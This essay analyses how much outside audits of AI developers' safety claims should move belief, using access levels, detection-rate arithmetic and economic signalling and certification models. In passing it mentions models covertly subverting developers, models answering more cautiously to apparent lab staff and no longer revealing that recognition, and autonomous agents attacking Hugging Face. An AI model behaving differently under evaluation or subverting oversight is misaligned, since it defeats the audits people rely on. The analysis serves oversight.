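# How far to trust third-party audits of AI developers' safety claims when auditors have limited access

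## What an outside audit of a safety claim is, and how much an endorsement should change belief

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. A company may state, for example, that a new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and release the model on that basis. An outside audit is a check on such a claim by a body outside the company. The *developer* builds the model and makes the claim. The *auditor* examines the claim and, if satisfied, publishes an endorsement. The *audience* (the public, customers, investors, insurers, regulators) has to decide how far to believe the claim, usually without seeing the evidence.

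*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more strictly, as a systematic examination of a developer's claims and practices that rests on deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, nothing in the industry yet met that definition at the end of 2025. Everyday usage is looser, and people may also take statements from self-described evaluators, assessors or reviewers for audits.

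The value of these statements became a pressing question in 2026. In July, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators close to the same access as their own staff. Many researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI did not keep that promise. Executives of six companies also signed a White House document that commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the document signalled that no government regulation would follow for now.

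### What developers claim

Some safety claims are about capability, meaning what a model can do if someone tries hard to make it do it. For example, a developer may claim, "This model has not crossed our danger threshold in biology." An auditor can refute this by convincingly getting the model past that threshold once. Other claims are about behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it lies or takes actions outside its assignment. Claims about safeguards concern the systems around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that flags misconduct. A developer may also claim that it follows its own safety policy, which concerns people and procedures more than software.

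A single safety worry can involve several claims that need different evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces four claims that Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for safety risks, agreed to assess at OpenAI. All four concern subversion, meaning a model working covertly against its developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An auditor with only chat access could partly assess whether tests bring subversion out, but could not assess whether a model had attempted it during internal use without seeing the company's logs.

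### Three kinds of outside check

Most published work consists of *testing a model*. The auditor gives the model a set of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. The results apply to the model as tested, in the settings tested. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about anything beyond those settings.

*Reviewing a developer's document* is a different kind of audit, in which the auditor judges whether the developer's written reasons for thinking the risk is low hold up. The evaluation nonprofit METR has done this several times for Anthropic. For the first review, METR (2025) received non-public evidence through existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined one part of Anthropic's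 February 2026 risk report. It drew on a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had much more information than the public, but Anthropic wrote the report, the draft review and the answers, so a reviewer in this position can catch a bad argument more easily than a missing fact.

*Auditing an organisation* means checking what the company does, such as who decides on a release, whether monitors cover every use of a model inside the company, and how staff respond when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of a model cannot answer these questions, because the risk arises from the combination of software, hardware and governance. A good test result doesn't show that the company would have acted on a bad one. In their survey of practice up to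 December 2025, they found comparatively little outside attention to safety culture or how companies govern risk.

### Levels of access

*Black-box access* lets the auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more than this at the end of 2025, and many used the same public product as any customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the public product's guardrails hide what the model could do without them, and that usage limits can leave too few trials for a statistically meaningful result. Developers can make black-box audits much more informative by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, switching off the filters, or showing the model's written reasoning. An auditor can then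 distinguish a model that cannot answer from one that refuses to.

There is a reasonable case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works the same way whatever the system's internal design. The paper's further claim, that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, now looks too strong. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model was apparently talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had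 recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so black-box auditors have lost that clue.

*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The auditor may see log-probabilities (the numbers from which the model picks each next word) and can use them to estimate how probable an answer is without waiting for it to turn up in samples. The auditor may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen data) to check for capabilities that ordinary prompting does not reach. With *white-box access*, the auditor can examine and modify the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the internal signals as it runs). Charnock and colleagues cite work in which attacks on these internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed. They call the risk a false negative, meaning a dangerous capability that the evaluator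 fails to detect.

*Organisational access* extends beyond the model to training data, logs, internal documents, code and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an influential argument for deeper access, calls this kind of contextual information "outside-the-box" and ranks it with white-box access as key to a rigorous audit. The amount of access varies widely. At the low end, Charnock and colleagues mention OpenAI's attestation to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the high end, an auditor reads the full internal test reports and transcripts, and can see whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that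 auditors primarily need people.

*Employee-like access* is, in METR's words, code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Anthropic began to give METR access under this name in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Since even the highest level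 of access has exclusions, an audience needs to know whether the excluded material could make a given claim false.

The levels of access can't be simply ranked from worst to best, because the usefulness of each depends on the claim being audited. An auditor with full access to a model's weights could not learn from them whether the company investigates its monitors' alarms. For a capability claim, an auditor with a helpful-only model and enough weeks may be able to test it reasonably well.

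### Time, staff, compute and the version on show

Auditors often have too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. SecureBio received four and cut the scope of its work to fit, according to NPR, which cited SecureBio's own disclosure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

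Staffing limits audits just as much. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had three researchers and six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives METR's estimate that a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident would take weeks or months. Computing power also limits audits, and it often comes from the company being examined. METR has disclosed that it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on AI companies' products, and that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

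An audit's value also depends on which version of the model the auditor sees. A version from early in the testing period may differ from the one that customers get. This problem dates back at least to the tests of GPT-4 by ARC, the research centre from which METR grew. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, those tests came with the caveat that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning by ARC itself. But testing only the final version can miss earlier problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Accurate findings can also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading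 within days or weeks.

### What an endorsement is worth

All these limits act on one quantity, the *detection rate* d: the probability that the auditor finds the problem when the safety claim is false. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on it. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after endorsement = odds before × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of endorsement if the claim is false)

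The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the auditor endorses true and false claims at the same rate, so an endorsement should not change belief.

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true before any audit, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the auditor is honest, endorses 95% of true claims and raises a false alarm on the other 5%. It endorses a false claim only when it misses the problem, which has probability 1 − d, where d is the chance that it finds the problem. (That probability is higher if the auditor might find the problem and keep quiet about it.) If d = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.19, so an endorsement raises the odds to 4.75 to 1 and belief to about 83%. If d = 0.9, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5, so an endorsement raises the odds to 38 to 1 and belief to about 97%.

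The same rule applies when the auditor refuses to endorse the claim, but it uses the chances of refusal instead, which are 5% if the claim is true and d if it is false.

| Detection rate | Belief before | After an endorsement | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 0.2 | 80% | about 83% | 50% |
| d = 0.9 | 80% | about 97% | about 18% |

Out of 100 such claims, 80 are true and 20 are false. Both auditors endorse 76 of the true ones. The weak auditor also endorses 16 of the false ones, and the strong auditor endorses 2. Their endorsements may be worded identically, so a reader can't judge how much "Independent experts found no problem" means without some estimate of d, the chance that the auditor catches a false claim. The weak auditor's endorsement raises belief in a claim by only 3 percentage points, from 80% to 83%, but its refusal lowers belief by 30 points, to 50%. A problem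 found with poor access is still a problem, but a clean result means little unless the auditor had good access.

Audiences seldom have the information they need to make the estimate. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on new models often omit the methods of outside tests and sometimes don't name the testers. Someone who thinks the weak and strong auditors are equally likely to have done the work should use the average d of 0.55, which puts belief after an endorsement at about 89%. Disclosures like SecureBio's, which said the work took four days on a reduced scope, are valuable because they let the audience lower its estimate of d.

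The relevant d also depends on the claim and the ways it could still be false. The developer has usually run its own tests first, so the remaining faults are those its methods missed, and an outsider who repeats those methods will probably miss them too. An auditor with different expertise is therefore more useful. A second endorsement may add little for the same reason. Two weak auditors who err independently raise belief from 80% to about 85%, but if both lack the same logs and the fault is in those logs, the second adds nothing. Some claims have stronger support. NPR quotes Mallen, who has doubts about tests, as seeing "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in the service of some very long-term goal.

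Real auditors can give more than two answers. An auditor that declines to endorse a claim because four days were too few has not found anything, so its refusal should not lower belief to 50%, as a refusal does in the table. If it would have run out of time whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief should not change.

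## When a developer's choice to be audited carries information

The arithmetic so far covers cases in which an audit takes place. Usually the developer decides whether to have one, and an audience may infer from that decision alone that a company that lets auditors in has nothing to hide. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants, salesmen and company managers. Whether it holds depends on how large a burden the decision imposes and who bears it.

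### Signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when the employer can't observe productivity before hiring. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1. More productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore *separates* the two groups, and the employer can infer productivity exactly from education, even though education doesn't raise productivity in this example.

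If the requirement is only 0.5, everyone meets it, because even a less productive worker ends up with 1.5 instead of 1. The groups then *pool*, or act alike, and the employer learns nothing from the diploma. Spence's general condition is that a signal can distinguish people only if it costs less for those who have the quality in question. Similarly, letting auditors in must cost a developer more, or benefit it less, when its safety claim is false. Staff time and computing power cost about the same either way, so the difference has to come from the risk that the auditors find the problem.

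Spence's employer also hires people, sees how they perform and corrects its beliefs until they match what it observes. Spence notes that a mistaken belief can persist without such experience. The audience for AI safety claims often lacks it. If a model does give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, years may pass before anyone finds out, and in the meantime people can go on overrating the endorsement of the claim that it would not.

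An unaudited safety claim is weaker still. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the listener can't check. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed sender will report only a rough range containing the truth, and that messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. The worst case is a sender who wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment with such a sender. An urn holds two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver says red. In theory, the receiver learns nothing from an uncheckable message of "red", but learns the ball's colour if the sender must either tell the truth or stay silent.

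A developer that calls its own model safe resembles this sender, though an outright lie is risky for the developer because of fraud law and because staff might expose it. Developers also release models often enough to build a reputation for honesty, which Spence's job applicants could not do. But concern for its reputation deters a company from making false claims only if those claims are eventually discovered.

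### When the risk of being found out is enough

Suppose that an endorsement is worth 10 to a developer, a published adverse finding costs it 5, admitting the auditors costs 1, and staying unaudited is worth 0. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the auditor endorses every true claim. A developer with a true claim then gains 10 − 1 = 9 from an audit. A developer with a false claim gets the endorsement with probability 1 − d and the adverse finding with probability d, where d is again the detection rate. Its expected gain is

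10 × (1 − d) − 5 × d − 1 = 9 − 15d

which is positive whenever d is below 0.6. If the developer can bury an adverse finding, the 5 drops out and the gain becomes 9 − 10d, which is positive until d reaches 0.9.

| Detection rate | Gain from a false claim, findings published | Gain from a false claim, findings buried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −5.25 | −0.5 |

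When findings are published and d is below 0.6, all developers ask for an audit, whether their claims are true or false, so the request carries no information. Above 0.6, only developers with true claims ask, and the audience could believe the claim before reading the report. The prospect of an audit deters developers with false claims from asking, so the auditor would never find anything wrong and might look superfluous. Separating true claims from false ones in this way is much harder when findings are buried, whether through a contractual veto over publication or by an auditor who keeps quiet to win the next contract.

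Severe penalties can make up for auditors' poor access, at least up to a point. A developer making a false claim is deterred from seeking an audit if the detection rate is above (V − c) ÷ (V + L), where V is the value of an endorsement, L is the loss from an adverse finding and c is the cost of admitting auditors. If L were 50 instead of 5, for example because an adverse finding blocked the model's release, a detection rate above 0.15 would be enough. However, if auditors raise false alarms on 5% of true claims, an honest developer expects to gain 6 from an audit when L is 50 but to lose 1.5 when L is 200, and so would decline the audit too.

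The example also assumes that developers know whether their claims are true. A company that believes a false claim will welcome auditors as readily as one whose claim is true. Its willingness to be audited may be good evidence that it isn't hiding a known fault, but it is no evidence about faults the company has missed. How much an audit reveals about those faults depends entirely on the auditors' detection rate.

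So far the value of an endorsement has been fixed at 10, but a sensible audience would adjust it. Suppose an endorsement is worth 10 if the audience is certain that endorsed claims are true, and proportionally less otherwise. Take 100 claims, of which 20 are true, and an auditor with d = 0.2. If every developer asks for an audit, the auditor endorses the 20 true claims and 64 false ones. An endorsed claim is then only 24% likely to be true, so the endorsement is worth about 2.4, and a developer with a false claim loses slightly by asking. A few of these developers drop out, until about 75 of the 80 remain and a quarter of endorsed claims are true. If 80 of the 100 claims are true instead, no developer with a false claim drops out, because the true claims keep the endorsement worth about 8.3 even when every developer asks.

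If audiences also grow suspicious of unaudited developers, so that staying out is worth −4, a developer with a false claim compares 9 − 15d with −4 and does better by accepting an audit as long as d is below about 0.87. Public pressure on everyone to accept audits therefore also brings in developers with false claims whom a moderately good auditor would otherwise have deterred. For example, an audience could not tell from the six companies' signatures on the White House document which of them had true claims.

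### Why silence should be bad news

A related but stronger argument is that developers with good evidence will always come forward, so audiences can assume the worst about the rest. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says a box holds "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the true number.

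The same reasoning would apply to a developer that has run ten safety tests, if everyone knows that it has the results. A developer that passed all ten will say so. Silence then suggests nine passes at best, so a developer with nine reports them to avoid being taken for one with fewer, and so on down to zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer treats anything missing as unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

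Both results need strong assumptions. Grossman's seller can't lie, checking his statement costs nothing, and buyers know that he knows how many apples he has. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" is similarly vague. It is easier to check a claim that a named version scored below a stated threshold on a named test, though this may still take an auditor weeks. An audience has more reason to distrust a developer's silence about specific claims like that than about vague ones.

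Grossman also considers quality that nobody can check cheaply. His solution is a warranty against something buyers can easily observe later, such as a car breaking down. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers can infer that his product is poor. A developer could similarly promise compensation for specified incidents, without involving an auditor. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, whereas harm from an AI model also depends on its users. A company also can't credibly promise compensation for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds its assets.

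### Innocent reasons for silence

Unravelling breaks down when a developer with bad evidence can pass for one with no evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information.

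Suppose half of 100 developers make true safety claims. Sixty have been audited, 30 with good results and 30 with bad, and those with good results publish them. The other 70 developers stay silent, and 20 of them have true claims, all among the 40 that were never audited. Silence therefore lowers the probability that a developer's claims are true from 50% to about 29%, well above the zero that unravelling predicts. If only ten of the 100 had been audited, silence would lower it to just 47%. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that thorough audits hardly exist in the industry, so the absence of one is very weak evidence about any particular company.

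The remedy is to let the audience know that evidence exists. If developers had to announce each audit when it began, with the auditor's name and the date of the expected report, the audience would notice if the report never appeared. Announcing an audit only after it has finished doesn't help, because a developer with a bad result can choose not to announce it.

Developers also have a reason to stay silent if publishing an audit would reveal trade secrets. Dye classes information as *proprietary* if its release could change the firm's future earnings. An audit report, for example, might reveal training methods that competitors could use. Suppose the strength of developers' evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 3 points in lost secrets. If everyone below 6 stays silent, the audience assigns the silent group its average value of 3. A developer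 with evidence of strength 6 then gets 3 whether it publishes (6 − 3) or stays silent. Developers above 6 therefore publish, while one with fairly good evidence of 5.5 stays silent, as do those with no evidence. If the cost is 5, almost nobody publishes.

Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, find the same kind of threshold in a model of managers and investors, with managers disclosing only sufficiently good news. They also find that more public information can make voluntary disclosure more likely. Public incident reports might likewise lead AI developers to disclose more private evidence, but that is a guess, because the model concerns share trading. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, extends the theory to managers who disclose selectively, which is closer to a developer publishing a report with passages removed.

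An auditor can help here without testing anything, by reading the secret material and stating that nothing in it undermines the claim. That statement provides the assurance of completeness that the buyer in Milgrom's model already has. METR was in a position to do this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because it had read the passages missing from the public version. The assurance covers only what the auditor saw, and the developer may be withholding other material from the auditor too.

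### Choosing the auditor, the scope, the version and the date

Besides choosing whether to be audited, developers can often influence who does the audit, which risks it covers, which version of the model the auditor sees and when the work starts. Each of these gives them a chance to disclose selectively, even if the auditor is honest and the report is published in full.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two aspects. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check at most one. The listener sets a rule in advance for which aspect to check and when to accept, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible when the speaker does whatever is most likely to get a yes.

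A numerical example in this set-up shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose the two aspects have independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the claim is true if the scores add up to at least 1.

| Who picks the aspect to check | Score needed | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor, without knowing the scores | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
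| Developer | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Developer | 0.67 | 22% | 11% |

If the developer picks the aspect to be audited and the auditor applies the ordinary standard, half of the false claims pass. If the auditor applies a higher standard, letting the developer pick produces fewer errors of both kinds than having the auditor pick blindly, because the choice reflects what the developer knows about its own strengths. An audit can therefore still be informative when the developer chooses its scope, as long as the audience knows who chose it and expects a stronger result.

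This depends on strength in one aspect making up for weakness in the other, and many safety claims don't work that way. A model that is dangerous in cybersecurity is dangerous even if it is harmless in biology. Suppose instead that the claim is true only if both scores are at least 0.5. If the developer picks the aspect, two-thirds of the false claims pass. If the auditor picks by tossing a coin, one-third pass. All the true claims pass either way. Raising the standard is a poor fix. Requiring 0.9 on the aspect the developer picks cuts the share of false claims that pass to 13%, but it also rejects 64% of the true ones. For claims that are only as good as their weakest part, the auditor should choose what to examine, preferably after the developer has committed to the claim.

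Milgrom's model can be used to interpret a narrow audit. He considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's observations, and finds an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone) in which the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer then infers that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. If a developer had results in ten risk areas and an auditor had time for three, an audience reasoning this way would take the weakest of the three as an upper limit on the other seven, but would have no lower limit for them. In the model in *Selected Facts*, however, the sender sometimes prefers not to reveal her strongest fact, so the receiver must allow that she may be understating her case. A modest published result therefore doesn't prove that the unpublished ones are worse.

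A developer that must publish its audit results can still choose a weak test. In the main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and has to report the full result. The judge thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and wants to convict only the guilty, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. If the judge will convict at a 50% chance of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and as many innocent ones as possible without the chance of guilt falling below 50%. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, and the judge convicts all 60.

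The same calculation applies to audits. Suppose an audience believes a claim with 80% probability and will rely on it at 90%. If the auditor endorses all true claims, it needs a detection rate of about 0.56 to persuade that audience. A developer that wants as many endorsements as possible has no reason to choose an auditor with a higher rate. The audience can get a better auditor by being harder to persuade. In the theory behind Frechette's experiment, a sender's messages become more informative as the level of belief needed to persuade the receiver rises. This assumes the audience knows how good the audit is. If it can't tell a detection rate of 0.56 from one of 0.2, the developer can choose the weaker auditor and get the same benefit.

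A developer can make repeated attempts at a favourable audit by waiting for a better version of its model or trying another auditor. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) criticise earlier theory for treating disclosure as a single decision about a single piece of news. In their model, a manager deciding whether to release one piece must also consider that another may arrive later. Suppose a developer quietly commissions three audits of a false claim, each with a detection rate of 0.6, and publishes only a favourable one. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three catch the problem is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the developer gets at least one favourable audit 78% of the time. With a detection rate of 0.9, it would still get one 27% of the time. An audience can guard against this only if it knows how many audits the developer commissioned.

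Developers sometimes have good reasons for these choices. They may delay an audit because the model isn't finished, or pick an auditor because few others know the field. An audience can discount a favourable result without assuming bad faith, because the discount depends on what the developer knew and could choose.

### What formal models of inspection add

In most of the theory above, the informed party chooses what to show. Two papers from 2026 instead analyse settings where an authority decides how much to inspect and the inspected party decides how well to comply.

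Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a narrow legal duty. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company should also remove the influence of that data from any model trained on it, a process known as machine unlearning. Thorough removal makes the model worse, so the company is tempted to cut corners. The authors use ε for the amount of influence that may remain, with 0 meaning complete removal. The auditor runs m tests, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the company is, in the simplest version,

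detection = 1 − exp(−m × ε)

A company that fails pays a fine and has to redo the removal to a minimum standard. The auditor cares about both better compliance and the fines collected minus the cost of testing.

In this model, small violations are the hardest to find and the least worth looking for. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, the auditor does best to run about three tests against a violation of ε = 1, which catch the company 95% of the time. Against ε = 0.1 it does best to run about seven, which catch the company only half the time. Below ε = 0.05 the auditor doesn't test, because the fines would not cover the cost. Extra tests and higher fines both improve compliance, but with diminishing returns, so the number of inspections is a poor measure of how strict a regime is. When fines are high and deletion requests numerous, the auditor may run fewer tests and still catch more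 violations, because companies have become careless.

Lin and colleagues then ask whether the auditor should announce in advance how much it will inspect. Announcing always raises the auditor's total payoff, because the auditor can commit to a level of inspection that takes the company's response into account, but it doesn't always improve compliance. If the auditor cares enough about its budget relative to compliance, it announces fewer inspections than it would have carried out unannounced, and the company removes less data. Lin and colleagues recommend disclosure because it is cost-effective, but their measure counts fines as a benefit, which matters to readers who care mainly about safety.

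Their reported gain for the auditor, up to 2,549%, is relative to an auditor who ignores the company's strategy. It comes from simulations calibrated on a handwriting classifier with 7,850 parameters, so it is almost no evidence about frontier models. The theory assumes that tests are independent and as powerful as mathematically possible, and that the auditor knows how much performance the company sacrifices by complying. The authors acknowledge that tests of the same model may share errors, which would make extra tests less useful. "Disclosed" refers only to the amount of inspection. If the test questions were published, a developer could train its model to pass them, and the theory doesn't cover that case.

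The assumption of a fine matters most for current AI audits. Outside evaluators of frontier models can't impose one, so the developer's loss comes from publicity or a delayed release. Even regulators with the power to fine may seldom use it. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, 1.3% of investigations by European data protection authorities led to a fine between 2018 and 2023.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) covers auditing in general, using applicants for welfare benefits or loans as examples. An authority announces how likely it is to audit each kind of report, and people then decide whether to tell the truth. Where several outcomes are possible, Das, Yu and Zhang assume the one that is worst for the authority, a sensible precaution when the people being audited may coordinate. They find that people whose true position is below a cut-off misreport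 it, while those above the cut-off are honest. A higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the authority. Under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the reports is no better than fixing them in advance.

Those assumptions include a penalty at least as large as the gain from lying, and an audit that never fails to expose a false report. An auditor with limited access is far from meeting the second. In their formula, someone who misreports expects the gain minus the probability of an audit times the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 15, a developer expects to lose by lying once the authority audits more than two-thirds of claims. If an audit has only a 60% chance of exposing a false claim, the developer still expects to gain by lying even when the authority audits every claim.

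## When a paid certifier tells the truth

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the auditor reports whatever it finds. But auditors have to pay staff and win future work, often from the developers they examine. Economists have modelled certifiers with such interests, with testing laboratories, accountants and credit rating agencies in mind. Their models give two separate reasons to discount an endorsement. An honest certifier may earn more by revealing very little, and a less honest one may endorse something it knows to be false.

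### Why an honest certifier may reveal very little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied an intermediary that learns sellers' private information and chooses how much to tell buyers. He showed that in a class of markets a monopoly intermediary does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

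For example, suppose products are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and each seller knows the value of its own. The certifier charges 49 and gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. If all sellers pay, buyers value a certified product at the average of 50, so each seller keeps 1. A seller who refused would be the only one without a certificate, and buyers who assumed the worst would offer it nothing, so it pays too. The certifier collects nearly the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing about which products are worth more.

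A certifier that published exact values would earn about three-quarters less. Its most profitable fee would be 25, which only sellers worth more than 50 would pay, and its income would average 12.5 per seller in the market.

The certifier sets a minimum standard when some products do harm. Suppose values are spread evenly from −50 to 100, and buyers refuse anything they expect to be worth less than 0. If every seller gets a certificate, a certified product is worth 25 on average, so the certifier can collect at most 25 per seller. If the certifier rejects products worth less than 0, the average rises to 50 and two-thirds of sellers qualify, so it can collect about 33 per seller in the market. A standard of 50 raises the average to 75, but only a third of sellers qualify and income falls back to 25. The most profitable standard is therefore 0, which keeps out the harmful products but doesn't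 distinguish among the rest.

A truthful certifier can charge sellers because buyers are suspicious of anyone without a certificate. If most sellers had no certificate, buyers would infer little from a missing one, and few sellers would pay. AI developers can still go without a thorough audit because almost none of them have had one. If public pressure or law made an endorsement necessary, auditors could sell one that meant only that a developer was not among the worst. To judge what it meant, an audience would need to know how many developers had failed to get it.

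Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose how good to make their products. Having a certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. The certifier can achieve its best result with anything from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure, so a vague certificate doesn't prove that the certifier was lax.

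Vague certificates are common outside AI. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as the American product tester Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy cost. This suggests an audience that wants exact audit results may need a rule requiring them.

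*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing, since a bribe could not buy a better certificate. But a certifier must reveal something to give producers a reason to improve their products, and this also gives them a reason to bribe it for a false certificate.

### Why honesty depends on future income

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when reputation alone can stop *capture*, the economists' term for a certifier selling false certificates. In his model, a new producer arrives each period with one product, worth between 0 and 1. The certifier can inspect it at cost c and sell an honest certificate at price p. It can instead take a bribe and certify the product as top quality without inspecting it. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, and if a certificate was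 false, they never trust that certifier again.

A producer too poor to want an honest certificate would pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier values that bribe at λ(1 − p), where λ is at most 1 and is lower when the bribe has to take an indirect form. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly received lucrative other work instead of cash. Honest certification earns (1 − 2p)(p − c) per period on average, because a share 1 − 2p of producers buy it. If income of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, Strausz's condition for honesty can be written as

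λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is the gain from one false certificate, and the right side is the present value of all future honest work. If inspection costs nothing and λ is 1, a monopolist charges 0.25. One bribe is then worth 0.75, or six periods of honest income, and the certifier stays honest only if δ is at least about 0.86. If each inspection costs 0.2, the monopolist charges 0.35 and δ has to be at least about 0.94. Expensive inspections make honesty harder to sustain because they reduce the future profit from honest work.

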